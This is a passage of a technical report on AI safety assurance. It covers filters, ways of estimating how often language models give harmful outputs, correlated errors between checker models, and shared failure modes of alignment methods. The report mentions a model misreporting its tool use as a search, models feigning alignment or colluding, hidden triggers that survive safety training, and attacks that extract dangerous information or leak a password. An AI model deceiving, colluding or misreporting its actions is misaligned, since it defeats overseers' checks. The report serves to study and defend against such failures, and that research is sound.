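| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), for AI in road vehicles | Extend both approaches to AI, including its training data and its performance after release |
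| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), for autonomous products | Write a safety case that supports every claim with evidence and reasoning |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on AI and functional safety | Decide whether existing safety methods can cover a given use of AI, or whether it needs extra ones |
| European aviation guidance (second issue, 2024) | Define the operating domain, show that the data covers it, and document how the component learned |

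These documents differ in authority. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 the agency published a first proposal for formal rules on trustworthy AI in aviation.

The National Academies report that many safety standards still do not address machine learning directly, and that some forbid certain uses of it. Most established methods rely on a written specification to check the software against. Newer documents replace part of that specification with requirements for data, scenarios and monitoring. This makes gaps easier to find, but it does not give developers a way to demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour for a neural network.

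### Are a language model's filters guardrails?

AI developers use the word "guardrails" for several kinds of safeguard, including training the model to refuse dangerous requests, adding instructions to its prompt, and running separate filters over queries and answers.

A separate filter resembles an engineer's guard because it sits outside the model, checks each output while the system runs and can block it. A chatbot can also fall back on refusing to answer, which is usually harmless. And checking an output can be much easier than generating it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that conventional software can check some AI-generated solutions. For instance, a short program can confirm that a timetable never puts one teacher in two rooms at once.

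The comparison is strongest for an AI agent with limited permissions. If a bank's payment software rejects every transfer above $100, the limit holds no matter what text the agent produces. The check is simple and independent of the model, and an engineer can inspect and test it.

Most filters have a harder task, because whether an answer is dangerous depends on its meaning, and sometimes on who is asking and why. The same chemistry may help a student or a poisoner. The filter must interpret the text, so it is usually another learned component and has the same difficulty as the car's guard. Refusal is not always a safe state either. A person who asks about an overdose may need an answer quickly, and an agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it unusable.

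Bloomfield and Rushby are even more critical of safeguards inside the model. They argue that a language model has a huge number of rare defects, and that further training and careful prompts will miss some of them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may make it safer, but does not create a separate component that can override the model when it fails.

An imperfect filter can still be worth using. Chemical engineers count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection even though they assume it fails one time in ten. But a filter's failure rate has to be measured on the dangerous answers that get past the model's own training, because those are the ones the filter has to catch. Suppose a filter catches 99% of a standard set of dangerous texts but only 60% of the dangerous answers that get past training. Its probability of failure on demand is then 0.4, not 0.01.

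## Estimating how often language models fail badly

A behaviour that appears in one output in a million will appear on average once a day if people send the model a million queries a day, and the chance of at least one occurrence on a given day is about 63%. ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At that volume, the same behaviour would appear about 2,500 times a day.

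Evaluations before release usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries. By the rule of three, a developer would need to check 3 million outputs and find no failures to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the rate of rare failures from far fewer outputs.

### Worst-query risk and aggregate risk

A query's elicitation probability, p (the chance that one sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour), measures how close the query comes to causing a failure even when every output so far has been harmless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to define the risk of a deployment with n queries:

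- Worst-query risk is the largest of the n elicitation probabilities.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

Suppose that 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. The worst-query risk is 0.0001, but the aggregate risk is 63%. The aggregate risk would be the same if one query had an elicitation probability of 0.63 and the others had zero. A developer could eliminate the risk in the second case by blocking that query, but blocking any one query in the first case would barely reduce it.

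Jones and colleagues also forecast the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries that routinely produce the behaviour. A query is included if its elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

The largest elicitation probability tends to grow as the number of queries grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective query. Jones and colleagues forecast this growth by converting each p to a score,

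score = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. The score rises with p and can take any value, whereas p cannot exceed 1. They then plot the highest scores from the evaluation against their rarity, fit a straight line and extend it.

Suppose that the top query in 100 has p = 10^-6 and the top query in 1,000 has p = 10^-4. The last two rows of the table are forecasts:

| Number of queries | −log p | Score | Highest elicitation probability |
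|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

Each tenfold increase in queries raises the score by 0.41, which means −log p falls by a third. If the analyst had extended log p itself in a straight line, the forecast probability would have reached 1 at 100,000 queries and an impossible 100 at a million.

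To write this as a formula, let S be the share of queries that score above a given level. The method assumes that among the highest scores

log S = a × score + b,

where a is negative. If Q is the score that one query in n exceeds, then S = 1/n at that score, and solving for it gives

Q = −(log n + b) / a.

The equation printed in the paper has −b where it should have +b. The first two rows of the table give a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. With those values, the printed equation gives a predicted worst-query risk of 99% for 10,000 queries, instead of the correct 0.2%.

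The same line also gives an estimate of aggregate risk. In the example, the forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries is 1.7%, but the forecast aggregate risk is about 10% because many other queries have probabilities only a little lower than that of the worst query.

Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line. It predicts that many tails are roughly exponential or Pareto, and the logarithm of an exponential tail is a straight line, though the scores may not have such a tail. Jones and colleagues support the double logarithm by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's average error tends to fall steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. They suggest that drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation. These arguments make the formula reasonable to try, but the case for it depends on how well it forecasts.

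### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological substances, all trying to extract dangerous information about the substance. They calculated the probability that a model would answer with one specific harmful sentence. Because a model assigns a probability to every token, they could calculate this directly, without sampling thousands of answers. They forecast from as few as 100 queries to as many as 90,000, for two Claude models and their versions from before safety training.

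For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average error of each method in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
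| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Extrapolating from the highest scores was clearly better, as expected if ordinary queries are a poor guide to extreme ones. But its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. The forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell with larger evaluations, from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000, and 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten.

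The direction of the error matters too, since an underestimate may lead a developer to release a model that is not ready. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the bell curve did so in 72%.

A model could word useful instructions in many ways, so the probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of how likely the model is to give them. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checking whether a key term appeared anywhere. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. But the forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries, and the probabilities were much larger than those of exact sentences, which left less room for error.

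The method also worked on queries that were not attacks. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions for jobs such as sales or medical advice, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of the bad answer was 0.06, about half the error of the bell-curve forecast. A model may answer a multiple-choice question one way and act another way when it can act, so these results are better evidence about the forecasting method than about whether models seek power or avoid shutdown.

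None of these tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion has to extrapolate by six orders. Jones and colleagues think the method would work at that scale, but nobody can afford to generate a billion queries to check.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Forecasting requires the elicitation probability of each evaluation query, and for most behaviours the only direct way to measure it is to sample many answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* for 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without adding any trick to bypass the models' safety training. A second model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

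| Model | One answer, always using the top-scoring token | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe and only slightly worse than Phi-4. With 10,000 answers per request, the gap between them and Phi-4 is large. These are small models, so the percentages are weak evidence about the largest current ones. But an evaluation that takes one answer per request would have the same limitation with any model that samples its output.

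Some of the increase could come from the judge's errors. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even for a model that never misbehaved. But for Olmo-3-7B, it flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of requests. The judge's errors therefore cannot account for most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, unless its error rate was much higher for some models than for others.

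### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of computation and still provides little information about probabilities much below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues reduced the computation by using importance sampling, which engineers also use to simulate rare traffic situations. They sampled from a second model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer to correct for this.

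Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to the query, and q(x) the probability that the second model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

elicitation probability ≈ average of [h(x) × p(x) / q(x)],

where the average is over answers sampled from the second model. Suppose that the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 times and the second model half the time. Among 500 answers from the second model, about 250 will be harmful, with an average weight of 1/5,000. Adding up the weights and dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000, as it should. If the researchers had taken 500 answers from the original model, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer at all.

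The second model has to resemble the original. If it gives some kind of harmful answer much less often than the original does, most samples will miss that kind and the estimate will be too low. Occasionally one such answer will appear with an enormous weight and make the estimate far too high. Long answers make this worse, because the weight is a product of one ratio for every token and small differences between the models compound. Angell and colleagues made their second model by shifting the original's activations so that it refused less often. They then blended it with the original and chose the blend that should give the steadiest estimates. Shifting activations requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside tester who can only send queries cannot use this method.

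Their estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The comparison cannot confirm much smaller estimates, because the researchers left out queries for which ordinary sampling found no failures. Even when the probability of failure is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 ordinary samples will contain none.

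They then used the method to measure how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more persuasive. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully was below one in a million, but it was 19% with the most effective rewording. A low probability for one version of a request is therefore weak evidence about other versions, and an estimate for a whole deployment needs many queries as well as many answers.

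Several newer methods aim at rarer events:

- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that the method of Angell and colleagues needs examples of the failure to begin with, which are hard to obtain if the failure is very rare. They train the second model without such examples. For events rarer than one in 10 million, they report an average efficiency more than 800 times that of ordinary sampling.
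- Liu and colleagues use no second model. They pause the original partway through its answers, copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights to compensate. This is a version of the splitting method for accidents that develop in stages. It gives the right probability on average even if the researchers misjudge which answers are promising, though the estimates then vary more.
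- Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compare ways to estimate how often random inputs make a model produce a particular token. The most accurate method under equal penalties was sometimes not the best when underestimates carried a heavier penalty, because a rival that tended to overestimate was then safer.

The largest efficiency gain in this list was measured on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, for events that a program can check exactly, such as whether certain tokens appear. Parulekar and Liu also used very small models. Judging whether an agent's long series of actions ends in disaster is harder, and nobody has yet shown that these gains carry over to that task.

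### When the evaluation misses a rare kind of query

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast of Jones and colleagues on about 85,600 real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They used eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and measured risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word.

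With 44 evaluation prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

One possible reason is that the evaluation set lacked a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum built an artificial example in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. A random set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When a set contains no attacks, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and no statistical method can learn about the attacks from prompts that do not resemble them.

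They did not show that this was what went wrong with the eleven models. In a separate analysis of WildChat, most of the scores they examined gave forecasts that were too high on average. Forecasts from the offensive-word score itself went from too low on average to too high when the evaluation set grew from 1,000 prompts to 5,000. The result for the eleven models is therefore a warning about small evaluation sets, and does not establish that the method always underestimates.

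To explain how the forecast can err in either direction, Schwarzer and Niekum divide its error into parts:

forecast − actual highest score = noise + curvature − missing inputs + a remainder.

The noise comes from random sampling of the evaluation set. Its distribution is the same for every model except in scale. With ten scores, the noise makes the forecast too high on average. The line treats the highest of 100 evaluation scores as a one-in-101 score, but on a logarithmic scale that score is usually rarer, so the line climbs too quickly. This may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

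The effect of curvature depends on the model. The forecast is too low if the scores in the tail rise faster than a straight line, and too high if they level off. Several of the WildChat scores seemed to level off near a maximum, which the line overshot. The term for missing inputs can only make the forecast too low. The remainder is small for some tails but not for others, including Pareto tails and those with a fixed maximum.

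If ordinary safety training lowers every score by the same factor, the tail of the score distribution keeps its shape, and the forecast can be as wrong as before.

### Training a model to be predictable

Since curvature and the effect of missing inputs depend on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose to train the model until the forecast fits it. At each step they do the following:

1. Split a large set of training prompts at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set.
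2. Fit the line to the highest evaluation scores and extend it.
3. Measure how far the highest deployment scores lie from the line.
4. Adjust the model to reduce that error, while penalising changes to its behaviour on ordinary prompts.

With these steps alone, the training can make the forecast accurate by making the model worse. When the researchers trained without a safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would raise an individual score.

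With that restriction, the typical forecast error in the password game fell from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to 0.3 on passwords not used in training. The squared error fell by a factor of about 60. Training the model to leak less and correcting the forecast without changing the model each reduced it by a factor of less than 6. The advantage was smaller in a second test, in which a program had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The new training reduced the squared error 14-fold, compared with 15-fold for ordinary training for better performance, and the new method was ahead only after the researchers also corrected both forecasts.

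The password result is of limited use because the training also cut the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and a developer gains little from accurately forecasting such an unlikely failure. A second version of the training, designed to keep the risk scores near their original values, better tests whether training can improve predictability without also lowering the risk. This version reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in the password game and 3.2-fold on toxic WildChat prompts, so the typical error on the WildChat prompts fell by a little less than half.

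In the first attempts on the WildChat prompts, the forecasts improved greatly, but the models stopped giving usable replies and produced mostly asterisks. The risk score was still excellent because a reply of asterisks never begins with an offensive word. The penalty for changing ordinary behaviour did not detect the damage because it was computed on the wrong token. In the later runs with minimal changes, the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

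Any training against a safety measurement can weaken the measurement in this way, so developers need checks that the training did not use. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum checked whether the models had learned to leak the password later in the reply, where the risk score would not register it. The original model leaked it in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies, after the first token in 170 of them, while the trained model leaked it in none.

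The training also requires examples of the rare inputs. The researchers tested new passwords and new grids, but only with the kinds of attack and trap used in training. A developer who already has examples of a new attack can use them in an ordinary evaluation. Neither the original forecast nor the trained model offers much protection against an attack that nobody has thought of.

### Replaying real conversations

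The forecasting experiments mostly drew their evaluation and deployment queries from the same source. OpenAI has tested whether it is fair to assume such a match for real traffic. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a method that takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which OpenAI compares with the share in real traffic after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, based on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

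Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. It could be compared with a standard set of difficult prompts only for disallowed content, such as sexual material, where it was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. The method had less of an advantage over simply assuming that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, it did better than that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories, largely because many rates stayed about the same.

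The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Williams and colleagues looked for the cause of the errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any remaining error must come from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as tools that respond differently. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the change in what users asked would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5. Past queries are therefore a fairly good guide to future ones for everyday use of successive models from one company.

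That reassurance does not extend to the rarest behaviours, because OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur about 12,500 times a day. The study also excluded business customers, developers who build products on the models and conversations with attached files, so it would not have detected changes in how people use the models in those settings.

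### Severity and users who adapt

These methods estimate how often an output occurs, but expected harm also depends on how much harm each output causes. Jones and colleagues counted answers that contained a key term. Angell and colleagues counted any answer that their judge scored above a threshold, whether it would help someone write a fraudulent email or do something far worse. If the harm per output has a heavy tail, a developer could know the frequency exactly and still have a poor estimate of total harm.

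The estimates also assume that queries come from a fixed distribution, but people who want a harmful answer can try again after a refusal. If a request has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Rewording the request may work much sooner, given how much the wording changed Phi-4's answers. Attackers can also share the queries that work. In the earlier example, the worst of 100,000 queries had an elicitation probability of 0.017, so it would probably fail if one person sent it once, but it would produce about 170 harmful answers if 10,000 people each sent it once.

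Testers can search for such queries themselves, which is the best way to learn that a failure is possible. But a search does not show how often users will find the same query, and it may miss queries that a different search would find. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt, and they suggest that developers keep measuring after release. If the highest elicitation probabilities in current traffic rise, the developer can update the forecast and act before the behaviour becomes common. This works for gradual changes but gives little warning of a new attack that succeeds on its first day.

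## Whether AI models and alignment methods fail together

Developers often use one language model to check another, for example as an output filter or an automated judge. This helps only if the checker tends to be right where the first model is wrong. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly on test questions with known answers. Errors on these questions are easier to study than dangerous failures but may not resemble them.

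### What models have in common

Language models have many possible coupling factors. Developers train them on overlapping collections of public text, so all of them can learn a mistake that is common on the web. Many developers adapt the same published base model. Most developers use similar architectures and training methods, and they may rely on similar evaluators. If the people or models that rate answers score confident wrong answers above hesitant correct ones, every model trained on those ratings may learn to give confident wrong answers.

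Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models from Meta did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A customer who buys models from two companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

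### Shared wrong answers

Kim and colleagues compared every pair of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

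Random guessing is a low standard for comparison, because some wrong options mislead people as well as models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions, but the gap is large.

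Two accurate models also agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree by chance on 0.8^2 + 0.2^2 / 3, or 65.3%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is about 0.28, compared with zero for independent models. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also distinguishes a confident answer from a near tie.

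### Agreement and capability

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA, their measure of how much models' mistakes overlap, rose with accuracy on both test sets. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency after controlling for shared companies and architectures. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with about five percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with only two for sharing a company.

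Goel and colleagues found only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions, so better models probably don't appear more alike just because they miss only the hardest ones. Mistakes in the answer key could also make better models appear more alike. If the key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, they are counted as sharing an error, and such cases make up more of the total as real errors become rarer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on estimation questions and found that removing suspect answers changed the average error per question by only about 5%. That is some reassurance, but small models make many real errors, so mistakes in the key affect their results less.

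For computer code, by contrast, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because they avoided simple errors that the others shared. The trend towards more similar mistakes is therefore well supported for multiple-choice questions and models up to early 2025, but it doesn't hold in general.

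### When one model checks another

Suppose the first model accepts a false claim with probability p_1 and the checker does so with probability p_2. If their errors have correlation rho, the chance that both accept it is

p_1 × p_2 + rho × √(p_1 (1 − p_1) p_2 (1 − p_2)).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. They tested 15 models from five families on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations as well as the models' own answers. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. If both models accept 10% of false claims, those correlations give:

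| Correlation | Both accept a false claim | Share of the first model's errors that the checker misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 42% |

A checker that fails on 10% of false claims overall therefore has a probability of failure on demand of a third or more. Halving the checker's error rate within the same model family would reduce false agreement from 4.2% to 2.9%, a larger reduction than switching to an equally accurate checker from another family would achieve.

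Switching to a checker from a different model family also had little measured benefit. False agreement was 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them, but with another type of classifier it was slightly higher across families. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more than family. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that choosing a checker by family is a weak strategy.

That conclusion applies to fairly frequent errors. When errors are rare, the first term of the formula is negligible, and the joint failure rate is roughly the correlation times the failure rate of one model. If each model fails once in 1,000 times and the correlation is 0.26, both fail about once in 3,800 times, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. The correlation then has the same role as beta in the beta-factor model. Lowering it from 0.36 to 0.26 would prevent over a quarter of the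 joint failures, but nobody has measured the correlation for failures this rare.

Shared errors also distort evaluations. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a mistake as correct when it would make the same mistake itself, so it overrates models weaker than itself. A developer who uses such a judge may underestimate a model's failure rate.

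### Panels of models

Adding judges does little once their errors are correlated. If k judges have an average error correlation of rho, their combined verdict is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × rho)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

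Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole panel fails. Consider two panels that each answer four questions, with three models on each panel:

| Question | Models wrong, panel 1 | Models wrong, panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both panels, each model is wrong on two questions, and any two models are wrong together on one question. But in panel 1 at least one model answers each question correctly, whereas in panel 2 every model gets question 1 wrong.

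Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed together more often than the correlations between pairs of models predicted. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, which is still above the prediction.

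Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures that would occur in ordinary use, because some models in a large group will pick the right option by luck. When Chen asked 79 science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model answered each correctly. When Chen removed the options, there were ten questions that no model answered correctly.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but weaker models sometimes outvoted it. Chen found that when models were about equally accurate, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

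A safety filter can block an output if any checker objects, instead of requiring a majority. A dangerous output then gets through only when every checker misses it, but there are more false alarms. If five checkers each object to 5% of harmless outputs, and do so independently, together they block 23% of them.

### Programs written by AI

Multi-version programming is a stricter test of diversity, because running a program shows exactly which inputs it fails on. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time on average, and a vote among five was correct 91% of the time.

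The improvement was only 44% of what independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure fell to 24%. Mixing programming languages raised the figure from 37% to 44%, and varying the prompt made almost no difference.

The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input allowed. There were about twice as many edge-case tests, which may explain part of the increase, because the overlap score rises with the number of tests even if the underlying correlation stays the same.

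Programs that failed different tests often contained the same mistake. One problem asked which cells of a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of test failures, but most relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored its layout.

Programs written by Knight and Leveson's students failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. For programs written by Ron and colleagues' AI agents, the figure was 3.7 times. The published counts imply that the agents' figure is lower largely because of one very poor program, which accounts for about three-quarters of the joint failures expected by chance. Without that program, chance would produce about 30 joint failures, while at least 419 of the observed ones would remain, roughly fourteen times as many.

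The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students' (27 of 48 never failed, compared with 6 of 27), but they were no more independent. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* adds that later experiments with people also had much lower error rates, so the students may be a weak standard for reliability. Some of the agents' failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle, and changing the model does not remove a coupling factor in the instructions.

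### Seven alignment techniques

Developers also combine methods for making a model's behaviour match what people intend, which researchers call alignment. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether those methods would fail under the same conditions. They consider seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate the model's outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer.
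- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns of internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them.
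- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, and a new AI learns from the combined result.

The failure modes are conditions that could defeat a technique. Developers may be unwilling to pay for it, or AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. A model may pretend to be aligned from early in training, or several models may collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may cause bad behaviour in many other areas, which is known as emergent misalignment. Judging an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it. Finally, good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. In this version of their table, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable:

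| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
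| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three methods at the top depend on feedback or labels, and they share five of the seven failure modes. They are also the easiest to add to current training, so developers are most likely to combine them. If early deception had a 10% chance of occurring and defeated all three, combining them could not bring the risk below 10%.

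Dung and Mai propose combining debate with representation engineering. Debate could expose a deceptive model, while representation engineering does not depend on a judge's ability to follow the argument or on two debaters refusing to collude. According to the table, each condition except bad generalisation is withstood by at least one of the two techniques. In the cost column, however, one technique cannot make up for the other, because a developer who uses both has to pay for both. Representation engineering with Scientist AI would in theory cover all seven columns, but Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than conventional models, which gives companies a strong reason not to use it.

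The table records judgments, and some of them conflict with the text. The text suggests that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as safe from both. One passage implies that representation engineering avoids bad generalisation, while another calls bad generalisation a key failure mode of the method. That one entry determines whether the proposed pair has a shared weakness.

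Shared failure modes also do not measure how strongly the failures of two techniques are correlated. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception may fail with different models or at different levels of skill. Techniques with no listed failure mode in common may also share an unlisted one. A "no" means only that a condition is not a special problem for a technique, not that the technique works. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and ask for experiments.

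There is a little direct evidence of shared failure. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour, and training against attacks all failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The developers of "unlearning", which is supposed to erase dangerous knowledge, proposed it as a safeguard separate from training a model to refuse, but Goel and colleagues cite a finding that it worked in much the same way.

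Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance to limit the scope of their study. These measures act on a model that may already be misaligned, so they could provide the diversity that similar training methods lack. The table therefore cannot show how well a developer's full set of layers would work.

### Radiologists and software

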